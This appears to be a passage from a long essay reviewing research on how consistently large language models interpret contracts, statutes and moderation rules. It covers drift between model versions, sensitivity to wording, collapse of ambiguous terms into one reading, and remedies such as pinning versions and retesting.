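The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement, which left unclear whether an abandoned divorce petition or a later one fixed the wife's payment, provides a small example of drift. In Arbel and Hoffman's original test, when the answer had to name a filing, Davinci-003 gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72 per cent, more than 100 times that of "first". OpenAI later withdrew that model and recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead. When Grimmelman and colleagues repeated the query on the replacement, "first" was more than twice as probable as "second".

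The figures are for one contract and one word in one sentence. Grimmelman and colleagues also mapped the other sentences GPT-3.5 might have produced. In "the … filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second", but in "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first". The rerun therefore shows that the published result did not hold after an update, but it is less clear that the newer model's complete answers would usually have favoured the husband.

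### Asking the same question again

A model's answer to the same question can reverse by chance alone. When Grimmelman and colleagues put Judge Newsom's two questions about landscaping to ChatGPT-3.5, it replied this time that an in-ground trampoline is "not typically considered landscaping". The reply depended on how the model had worded its definition of landscaping in answer to the first question. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", a yes on the trampoline was three times as likely as a no. If it contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the second answer tended to be no. A judge would probably have thought the two definitions equivalent.

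Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, so that each case had a serious argument on both sides. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party, and changed the names to make it harder for a model to recognise the case from its training. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to name the winner of each case, 20 times in identical words, with the temperature set to zero. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner. Claude was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 per cent and Gemini on 50.4 per cent. They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, at its fixed temperature of 1, and it was unstable on 14 of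 them.

Temperature zero is supposed to remove chance, and the companies do not disclose enough to establish why answers still vary. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest one possible cause, which is that cloud services perform the same arithmetic in a different order from one request to the next. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can alter the last digits of the total. This seldom matters, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

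The percentages count even a 19-to-1 split as unstable, and GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions close to that end of the range. The cases were also deliberately hard. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only different weights on the same arguments. In a case on commercial speech, for example, the answers differed on whether a restriction went further than necessary. Judges also disagree about how to apply such standards, but they are not allowed to decide by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a judge whom Virginia's Supreme Court removed after he decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

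### Asking in other words

In *Prompting from the bench* (final version June 2026), Abhishek Purushothama, Junghyun Min and colleagues kept the facts of each dispute fixed and varied the form of the question. They used 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation system damaged in an accident was a car "accessory". The simplest of their nine forms asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was or was not covered, or offered the two answers as options A and B. The researchers tested all of these on GPT-4 and on 14 models that anyone can download, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families.

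Researchers asked 15 models about 138 disputes, putting each question in nine forms. A model gave the same answer to all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three small Llama models each gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the simplest form. The larger Llama-70B's share of findings for the policyholder shifted by more than 40 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with changed from "is covered" to "is not covered".

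Giving the same answer to all nine forms of a question is a hard test. One form asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five of the 138 disputes, but on 125 it gave the same answer to at least seven forms. The awkward forms do not explain all of the inconsistency, because the models' answers were still unanimous in only a third of cases when the four most troublesome forms were left out.

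The researchers also compared the models with about 30 people per dispute. They used *R*², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit and 0 for no linear relation, to measure how well a model's probability of answering "covered" predicted the share of people who thought so. GPT-4 did best, at 0.60, but only when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Even with a probability cut-off chosen afterwards to fit the human answers, it matched the majority in only 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 per cent. In one dispute, the policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought the damage was covered.

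The researchers chose mostly models with little post-training, because Newsom's argument relied on the training text. Newer models are more consistent. *Prompting from the bench* cites a follow-up by Dawson Petersen and two of its authors, who tested GPT-5 on similar disputes. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers were relatively robust to rewording but still matched human judgements poorly. A court that tested such a model only by rewording its question could therefore get the same unrepresentative answer every time and be reassured by the consistency.

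Jonathan Choi, another critic, took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's first article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rewordings of each. Choi concluded that models' legal judgements are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman object that Choi reported how widely the models' scores spread but not how often the verdict changed. If a rewording lowers the borrower's probability of winning from 95 to 70 per cent, the borrower still wins. They estimate from Choi's figures that GPT-4.1's verdict flipped on at most 3 per cent of the rewordings in two disputes, 2 to 9 per cent in a third, and 28 to 52 per cent and 31 to 47 per cent in the other two. So even by their estimates, the result in two of the five disputes could depend heavily on how the question is worded. They reply that all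 five disputes come from the most contested questions in appellate litigation. That is true, but those are also the questions on which a judge is most likely to want help.

The way researchers extract an answer also affects these numbers. Arbel and Hoffman point out that for one dispute, one of Choi's two methods implied a flip rate of at least 28 per cent and the other a rate of at most 3.5 per cent. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to wording in general benchmarks comes from rigid scoring, which misses correct answers phrased in an unexpected way. The variation shrank substantially when an LLM graded the answers.

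Wording now makes almost no difference to the best models when a question has a fixed answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, whether it was given no special instructions, an expert persona or a constrained format. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026), a test of constitutional reasoning, however, 19 models labelled fewer than 70 per cent of some 196,000 items correctly, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers, including those of reasoning models. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote expert legal questions in plain and then in distressed language. The effects differed greatly across three frontier models, and the most robust was almost unaffected. Few claimants write like lawyers, so an agency would want to know how much such changes in language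 affect its own model.

### Asking another company's model

The most striking gap between models comes from a study of advice. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, a working paper by John Rizner, a product manager at the legal-software company Filevine, which issued the paper, summarises an experiment he ran with Matthew Krzus. They collected 158,388 recommendations from five models on whether a party should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity when it can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach in 100 per cent of cases, one of Google's Gemini Pro models in 71.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9 per cent. Every model correctly calculated the point at which breach became profitable, so differences in arithmetic cannot explain the gap. Rizner thinks it may be due to different normative guardrails.

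Small additions also changed the answers. Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract, raised the rate of breach recommendations by 8.9 percentage points on average. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate by 24.4 points for Claude Opus 4.1 but lowered it by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 recommended breach 100 per cent of the time with or without that instruction.

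The models in this experiment, however, were recommending what to do about a clear contractual obligation, and people who agree on what a contract means can still disagree about whether to honour it. The 96-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how far models differ in interpretation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures are more relevant. Each pair of their three models named the same winner between 70 and 79 per cent of the time, on cases chosen for their difficulty. An agency that changed suppliers could still expect many close cases to come out differently.

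### How a steady approval rate can hide drift

An agency might let a model's reading of the statute determine the result of 50,000 benefit claims a year. When the supplier updates the model, the agency runs a year's claims through both versions to see the effect. It might find that 2,000 claims (4 per cent) change from approval to denial and another 2,000 change from denial to approval. The approval rate would stay the same, but 4,000 people would get a different answer under the same law and on the same evidence.

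An agency that watches only its approval rate will miss this. Complaints will reveal at most part of it, because the 2,000 people who gain have no reason to appeal.

Accuracy scores can also hide interpretive drift. Engineers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the opposite a positive flip. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, not how many of each occurred. Suppose both versions are right on 90 per cent of the agency's 50,000 claims. They may be wrong about the same 5,000 claims or about two entirely separate groups of 5,000. If the groups are separate, the update changes 10,000 answers without changing the score.

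Little of the legal evidence tracks how the reading of a particular text changes between models. The Famiglio rerun does this for a single contract, from one model to its successor. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* compares GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on whether clauses in German employment contracts are legal. It reports that performance declined with reasoning, which it calls "overthinking". This is a good reason not to assume that a model with stronger reasoning will read contracts better, but an accuracy score doesn't show which employees' clauses went from being judged illegal to being judged legal.

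The agency also has to allow for chance before it blames the update. If the old version approves a claim with probability *p* and the new version approves it with probability *q*, then two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of the new version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run of each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if both versions are equally likely to approve the claim.

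So the agency should run each version twice on the same claims. If the two versions give different answers on 8 per cent of claims, and each version's own two runs differ on 3 per cent, the extra 5 points are evidence of drift. If each version's own runs also differ on 8 per cent, the comparison gives no evidence that the update changed anything. The 4,000 people would then have received different answers by chance, a problem the agency had before the update but had not noticed.

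### Human readers vary too

Defenders of machine interpretation point out that benefit adjudicators and judges also disagree with one another. Arbel and Hoffman cite a study which found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. They also recalculated part of Choi's data, on everyday questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the group average, while the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 19.7 to 24.1 points from it.

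That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a court should consult a model only if it is steadier than people. But it weakens the original argument of proponents, who recommended LLMs because they condense the usage of millions of writers. On these figures, consulting one is about as informative as asking one random member of the public.

Arbel and Hoffman have stronger evidence from their own experiment. They took real contracts, removed a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and models to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were correct about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time, and the models 88 per cent of the time. Different models with different prompts also kept giving the same answer. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models' success rate fell to about 60 per cent, still better than any human group. Predicting a missing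 term is a different task from choosing between two readings of an existing term, but the experiment shows that models can be both consistent and correct about what parties agreed when the rest of the contract contains enough evidence.

A model update can affect every claim on the same day, whereas replacing one of an agency's 200 human adjudicators affects about one claim in 200. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that the models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. The models also leaned towards governments and corporations. On a question about the detention of immigrants, a model's rating was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of pairings. Less variation is good for two people who claim in the same month, since they are more likely to get the same answer. But if the shared leaning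 is wrong, claimants are less likely to reach a reader without it.

### What the remedies cure

An agency can try to prevent drift by specifying an exact version of a model and refusing updates. This works only if it also fixes the standing instructions, the settings and the collection of documents that the system searches, because a change in any of these can alter a reading even when the model stays the same. The supplier can also withdraw the version, as happened with Davinci-003. An agency that stores its own copy of an open-weight model avoids that risk, but it also keeps the model's mistakes and has to supply every new statute and judgment itself.

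Fixing the model version doesn't stop answers from varying with chance or wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used exact, dated versions, and the answers still changed from one call to the next. Asking the same question repeatedly helps more with this variation. If a model names the same winner in 70 per cent of its answers, the majority of 21 independent answers will name that winner about 97 per cent of the time. If the model is split evenly, the majority is equally likely to name either side, and it makes sense to send the case to a person.

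Institutions that do want updates can retest the model. Before switching, the agency runs a set of decided claims through both versions and examines each claim whose outcome changes. This catches changes that don't show up in the approval rate, and a person can judge whether each one corrects an old error or introduces a new one. The size of the set limits what the test can find. If 500 randomly chosen claims produce no changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of cases), or 300 claims a year in an agency that handles 50,000. Rare kinds of claim may hardly appear in the set. Published decisions are also a doubtful test, because a model may have learned the outcomes in training. Hidden contract terms like those in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment provide known answers, though only about what the parties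 wrote. For a disputed standard such as "reasonable", the test can show that the answer has changed but not which answer was right.

Another possibility is to consult several models and take the majority answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data offer some support for this, because the questions that made one model unstable were mostly not the ones that made another unstable. A majority vote can therefore cancel out some of the models' random variation, but not the mistakes they share. The three models agreed with one another at least 70 per cent of the time but with the courts only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. When Grimmelmann and colleagues turned the Famiglio dispute into a multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models both tended to choose option A, whichever answer it contained. Arbel and Hoffman, who favour using models, concede that their models' errors were strongly correlated,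 and say that a panel makes a result easier to replicate and contest but does not independently verify it. A panel also needs a rule for ties. Theirs required a strict majority and gave no answer on eight of 119 contracts.

Rizner recommends that parties who expect to rely on AI consider naming a "model of record", the one model and version whose reading will count. If they agree on the model before a dispute, neither side can keep trying models until one supports its position. They can still try different wordings of the question unless they agree on that too, and a contract clause that names a model raises further problems when the supplier replaces it. Naming a model also doesn't make its reading correct. If Rizner's results carry over even partly from advice to interpretation, the person who chooses the model of record may be deciding some later disputes in advance.

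## What is lost when a model settles an ambiguous text

Even a model that gave the same answer every time would have to pick a reading when a text reasonably supports two. Drafters often write such texts deliberately. Legislators who want different things can all vote for a phrase if each expects it to be read their way, and diplomats draft treaty clauses in the same way. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), on automated content moderation, treats ambiguity in platform rules as a deliberate feature that lets human moderators handle new situations without the rules being constantly rewritten.

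This works only if somebody settles the meaning later. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways American law does so. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, legislatures amend laws that courts have struggled to apply, and courts follow earlier rulings. A court can also strike down a criminal law so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids. Judges sometimes choose to leave a question open by deciding only the dispute in front of them or by turning away a case that has come too early. When an institution does settle a meaning, people can usually find out who chose it and why, and the losing side can appeal or press for a change in the law.

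### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when an LLM encounters a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the deliberation and dispute through which people would normally settle the meaning. Their definition covers vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, but excludes words with several dictionary senses when only one fits the context, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river.

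People settle ambiguities too, but a cheap, constantly available LLM applies the same tendency across a huge number of questions. Users may also take its polished reply as final, whereas they would have discussed a colleague's opinion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that courts and agencies follow recognised procedures and that people can contest their decisions. This last difference depends on how an institution uses the model. Judge Newsom, for example, published his prompts, the replies and his own reasons, so anyone who disagreed could answer him.

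Four of the nine risks in their taxonomy matter most for rules. "Displacement of interpretive authority" means the power to settle a meaning moves from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy the model. "Normative smuggling" means the model presents as neutral an answer that rests on a value judgment the user never made. For example, if a manager asks which applicant is the most qualified, the model may name one without mentioning that it ranked productivity above teamwork. "Interpretive lock-in" occurs when later documents and datasets reuse a model's first reading until it becomes the default. "Monoculture" occurs when different systems all resolve a term the same way, and people come to think it only ever had one meaning.

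Experiments have found models making hidden choices of this kind. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines LLMs that grade pairs of answers against a list of criteria. If the list gives no weights, answer A may beat answer B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one permissible weighting and lose by the same margin under another. In a controlled test with five yes-or-no criteria, the instructions required the model to defer whenever the criteria favored different answers. Models without a reasoning step instead applied a majority rule of their own, choosing the answer that met more criteria. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found a similar habit in legal reasoning. Across all the models and methods it tested, the most common error was to fill gaps in the text with assumptions and treat an open conclusion as established.

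### Rain on a hospital roof

In June 2020 a thunderstorm flooded the basements of Norwood Hospital in Massachusetts. Rain also pooled on the roofs and a second-floor courtyard and seeped into the floors below. The hospital's owner had up to $750 million of property insurance and the company that ran the hospital had up to $850 million, but their policies capped payments for "Flood" at $100 million and $150 million respectively. The policies defined a flood partly as inundation caused by "surface waters". Each policyholder claimed more than $200 million. Everybody agreed that the water in the basements was surface water, but they disputed whether the water on the roofs was too.

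Kafker (2024), in *Zurich American Insurance Company vs. Medical Properties Trust, Inc*, wrote for the state's highest court that both sides' readings were reasonable. The policyholders argued that surface waters are waters on the surface of the earth, like the waves, tides and overflowing rivers in the same definition. The insurers argued that a roof is also a surface, and that the definition expressly mentioned the inundation of "structures". Dictionaries did not settle the question, and courts elsewhere had split. Each side claimed a majority of those courts, but Kafker found no clear majority for either.

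In Massachusetts, a term is ambiguous only if it supports more than one meaning and reasonably intelligent people differ over which is right. A disagreement between the parties is not enough. The court found "surface waters" ambiguous, so it applied *contra proferentem* and read the term against the insurers, who could have defined it to include rain on a roof. Six days later, the First Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling for the insurers in *Zurich American Insurance Company v. Medical Properties Trust, Inc* (2024).

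Suppose another insurer uses an LLM to decide claims under a policy that excludes surface water damage altogether. (The Massachusetts court treated the hospital's caps much like exclusions, because they had a similar effect.) After a wet winter, the insurer receives 1,000 claims of $20,000 each for rain that pooled on a roof and came through the ceiling. The model gives the insurer's reading a probability of 60 per cent and the policyholder's 40 per cent. The outcome depends on how the system turns those probabilities into decisions.

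| How the system decides | Claims paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the likelier reading | 0 | $0 |
| Draws a reading at random, 60 to 40 | about 400 | about $8 million |
| Applies *contra proferentem* | 1,000 | $20 million |

The model's sixty-to-forty split in the first row may be a fair estimate of how sensible readers would divide. The error is choosing the likelier reading when the legal test is whether the less likely one is reasonable. Let *q* be the probability of the policyholder's reading and *t* the lowest probability at which a reading still counts as reasonable. If the likelier reading is chosen, the insurer pays the claim only when *q* is above 0.5. Under *contra proferentem*, it pays when *q* is at least *t*. If *t* were 0.25, the two methods would give opposite results for every value of *q* from 0.25 to 0.5. Courts have never set a figure for *t*, and a model's probability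 is at best a rough guide to whether a reading is reasonable.

Besides the money, the policyholders would lose evidence that the term was ambiguous. Kafker treated the split among earlier courts as confirmation of that ambiguity. If one model had decided all those disputes, a court looking for a consistent interpretation would have found one, in the insurers' favour. The insurer would also have no reason to write a clearer policy, since it would already win every dispute over the unclear one.

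A better prompt could avoid much of this. The federal court had asked the Massachusetts judges whether rain on a roof "unambiguously" counts as surface water, not just whether it counts. A model given that question and the rule on ambiguous terms might well approve all 1,000 claims, but the insurer that wrote the policy also writes the prompt.

### Making the readers agree

He et al. wanted to know how much readers disagree about the rules that govern AI systems themselves. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare draft answers, and developers use its judgments to train the final model. One such principle favours the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". The judging model's interpretation of this phrase will influence how the trained model behaves.

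Researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution into commands and asked five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of judges giving each answer. Entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges split in 86 per cent of conversations over the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and in 94 per cent over a rule about recognising equality.

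The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and added one of twelve instructions modelled on legal theories and canons. One instruction told the judges to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, another to serve the rule's purpose, and another to treat any list as complete. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations.

| What the reply had to do | No instruction | Most effective instruction |
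|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word some effect) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (treat lists as complete) |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (serve the purpose, or reconcile the parts) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (reconcile the parts) |

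The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the disagreement. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they use the best of twelve instructions, chosen after the results were known, and no instruction was best for every rule. Telling the judges to serve the rule's purpose reduced disagreement over assumptions about the user but left disagreement over human control roughly unchanged, at 0.66.

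Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, though on a different measure. Here a single model applied each of five rules under all twelve instructions, and entropy measured how much its twelve answers disagreed. Another model proposed new wordings. On conversations not used in the rewriting, the best wordings cut average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. When He and colleagues asked seven people whether the new wordings had substantially changed the rules' meaning, most thought the selected versions had not.

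One of those versions produced agreement by dropping a duty. The original rule said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new one says only that it must not "promote or condone" them. A literal reader could find that a recipe for onion soup breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but every reader can see that it complies with the new one. A legislature could reasonably make that change, but here an automated search for consistency made it. Another rewriting method did worse, turning a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

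Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the aim of the exercise. They think disagreement over what benefits humanity reflects several defensible moral positions, and that He and colleagues wrongly treat it as noise. If all five judges had agreed, the model would still have made a contested choice, but the agreement would have hidden it, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues would find more troubling than open disagreement.

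Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the study used the principles. Anthropic wrote them to help a model choose the better of two replies, but He and colleagues turned them into absolute commands and applied them to ordinary chatbot conversations, many of which presumably had nothing to do with the rule being applied. Judges who differ over whether a reply about spreadsheets shows "a desire solely for humanity's benefit" may not disagree about morality. The 86 per cent is therefore weak evidence of moral pluralism, although the objection to hidden choices does not depend on it.

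The main reply to the objection is that many decisions need one answer. An insurer has to pay a claim or refuse it, and two policyholders with the same leak should get the same result. Gur-Arieh et al. accept that models must often select a single interpretation to be useful. He et al. accept that ambiguity can be worth having, but consider it riskier in AI training, where no court reviews the model's reading. The Massachusetts court gave one answer but also set out the two readings and its reason for choosing between them, which suggests a way to settle a question while keeping the ambiguity visible.

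### Library books in Mason City

An Iowa law signed in May 2023 required books in school libraries to be "age appropriate" and barred any with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Education Week (2023) reported that the state's summary of the law contained no advice on how to comply, and that the state expected each district to write its own procedures. The Mason City district had about three months before the new school year.

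An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to check a shortlist of library books for sexual content, according to *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*, for which Popular Science interviewed Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible. Exman and other administrators listed commonly challenged books and took off the list those challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" They put a book in storage whenever the reply was yes, and removed 19 in total, including *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. This process was narrower than other accounts suggest. Hagy (2023), in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*, describes the district as using ChatGPT to filter its catalogue, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that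 the district screened the whole catalogue this way.

Exman considered "age appropriate" rather subjective and the question about sex acts more objective. But that question also has borderline cases, because it is unclear how much a novel must tell the reader before it "describes" a sex act. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the Bible as a book that could be judged either way, and a yes or no from ChatGPT doesn't show that uncertainty. The Gazette, which first reported the story, noted that the law defines "sex act" by reference to a section of the Iowa Code. The question that Exman quoted did not include that definition, so ChatGPT relied on whatever sense of the words it had picked up in training. The question also gave only the book's title, so the reply could be wrong about its contents.

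Popular Science asked ChatGPT whether the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", and it identified only four that did. The district had asked a different question, so this doesn't show that its answers were wrong, but it does show how much they depended on the wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) updated its story to report that the district had reversed its ban on *Friday Night Lights*.

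People did take part in the decision. Exman had read and taught many of the books, and a school librarian found nothing surprising on the final list. That review could catch a book that ChatGPT had wrongly flagged, but not a borderline book for which it had answered no, because such books never reached the list. Exman said the district wanted a "defensible process", which is understandable given the deadline. But to defend the process, the district would have to give its own account of what counts as a description, and ChatGPT's answers did not supply one.

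### Built-in definitions of hate speech

Online platforms face the same problem in far more decisions. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites Meta's figure that, of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram, AI tools detect about 95 per cent before any user reports it. A platform that buys such a tool may also adopt the definition of hate speech built into it.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, which combined 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech. Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Google's Perspective gave them 0.51. For hateful sentences about Christians, the systems' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

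These gaps are hard to interpret because some services report a confidence level that a sentence breaks a rule, while others report how toxic it is. Two platforms could also set different cut-offs and remove the same posts. Sentences that praise a group but refer to it by a slur are more revealing. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful whatever the context, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. A platform could defend either policy, but its users would probably want to know which one it had adopted.

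A platform can regain some of that choice by writing down a definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested definitions of varying detail on three datasets and found that more detailed ones reduced missed hate speech in some cases and false alarms in others. But a model may rely on the text less than its operator hopes. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content under written policies, warns that a model trained on ambiguous policies can succeed by learning what generally "seems" problematic, without learning to follow the instructions.

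*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, which has 177 rules. Making the instructions more or less detailed left 95 to 96 per cent of each model's decisions unchanged, and neither model cited about 40 per cent of the rules. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, one more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it. Human annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40 per cent of these cases. The rules a model cites may not be the ones that produced its answer, but they at least give a moderator something specific to dispute.

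### Showing both readings, abstaining and asking a person

The simplest remedy is to have the LLM state the rival readings instead of answering only yes or no. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes a format in which the model returns several answers, each paired with the interpretation behind it. For the hospital, it might say that the cap does not apply if surface waters must be on the ground, but does apply if water on a roof counts. This would help a lawyer or a claims manager, but a system that pays claims automatically would still need a rule for choosing between the readings, such as *contra proferentem*.

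A model can also show too many readings. A reading has to be reasonable before it counts, even if a policyholder would welcome a model that found an ambiguity in every exclusion. *Know Your Limits* also tested formal solvers, programs that accept a conclusion only if it follows logically from stated premises. While language models risk filling gaps, the solvers frequently left a case undecided because a premise was unstated. An agency relying on a program that abstained so readily would send most of its work back to people.

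Developers need tests in which "ambiguous" can be the correct answer, but many tests do not allow it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) notes that items in rating tasks often have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater understands the instructions. A test that accepts only one penalises a model for giving another defensible answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a test of 138 insurance questions that allows the answers yes, no and "it's ambiguous". A question counts as ambiguous if ordinary people disagreed strongly about coverage. This rewards a model for recognising ambiguity, although disagreement among laypeople is only a rough stand-in for a court's finding that both readings are reasonable.

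Another approach uses a model's inconsistency to detect ambiguity. In *CoPE*, researchers had an LLM-powered system label the same content under differently worded versions of a policy. Where small differences in wording changed the labels, they looked for the ambiguous phrase and clarified it, and people decided the remaining cases. This approach works less well as models become more consistent. A model as robust to rewording as GPT-5 could interpret an ambiguous term the same way every time, leaving the ambiguity undetected.

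*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) instead defines a text's ambiguity by how far people with different interests would disagree about whether concrete actions comply with it, and estimates this using invented cases and simulated raters. That definition is closer to the Massachusetts test, which depends on whether reasonable people would differ. The simulated raters are probably the measure's weak point, because models' answers tend to vary less than people's, and the measure will miss any disagreement the raters fail to reproduce.

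Once a system has found an ambiguity, someone has to resolve it. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* recommends automating decisions only where the rules clearly support the outcome, and leaving the rest to human judgment. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds that moderation requires deliberation, appeals and a sense of the community's values, which a policy in a prompt does not provide.

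It also matters whether the system refers each case or the question the cases share. If the insurer sent each of its 1,000 roof claims to whichever adjuster was free, it would pay for 1,000 reviews and probably get inconsistent results. It could instead refer the meaning of "surface waters" once to someone with the authority to decide it, and apply the published answer to every claim. The First Circuit did much the same when it paused the hospital case and sent its question to the Massachusetts court, which answered seven months later.

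## Following the letter of a rule or its purpose

A rule can be clear and still produce a result its author would not have wanted. For example, a restaurant might forbid dogs because noisy pets have been disturbing its customers. A blind man then arrives with a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey. The guide dog breaks the words of the rule but not its purpose, and the monkey does the opposite. The meaning of "dog" is not in doubt, so the reader cannot resolve either case by reinterpreting the word and has to decide how much weight to give the purpose.

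A formalist decision-maker applies the legal rules to the facts and disregards anything the rules do not make relevant, such as sympathy for one side. A "realist" one also weighs fairness and other broader considerations. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, draws this contrast. Formalism is different from accuracy, because a formalist can misread a precedent, and a judge moved by pity can happen to reach the legally correct result. It is also different from textualism, a view about what enacted words mean. A formalist judge will follow a binding precedent that reads a statute in light of its purpose, even if a textualist would think the precedent wrong.

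### Guide dogs and monkeys

The restaurant is one of four settings in which *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) compared people with LLMs. The others were bans on vehicles in a park, shoes in a home and shooting wild animals. In each setting, one character broke both the words and the purpose of the rule, one broke only the words, one broke only the purpose, and one broke neither. The researchers asked 115 people and four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character "broke the rule". Some rated stories already online, while others rated matched stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

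Both the wording of a rule and its purpose affected every model's ratings. In the old stories, violating the wording raised a model's rating by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and violating the purpose raised it by 1.7 to 2.6. In the new stories, the effects were closer together, at 2.6 to 3.5 points for the wording and 2.4 to 3.2 for the purpose. People also gave the wording a little less weight in the new stories, which the researchers had not predicted. Merely repeating published answers would not explain why the models shifted in the same direction.

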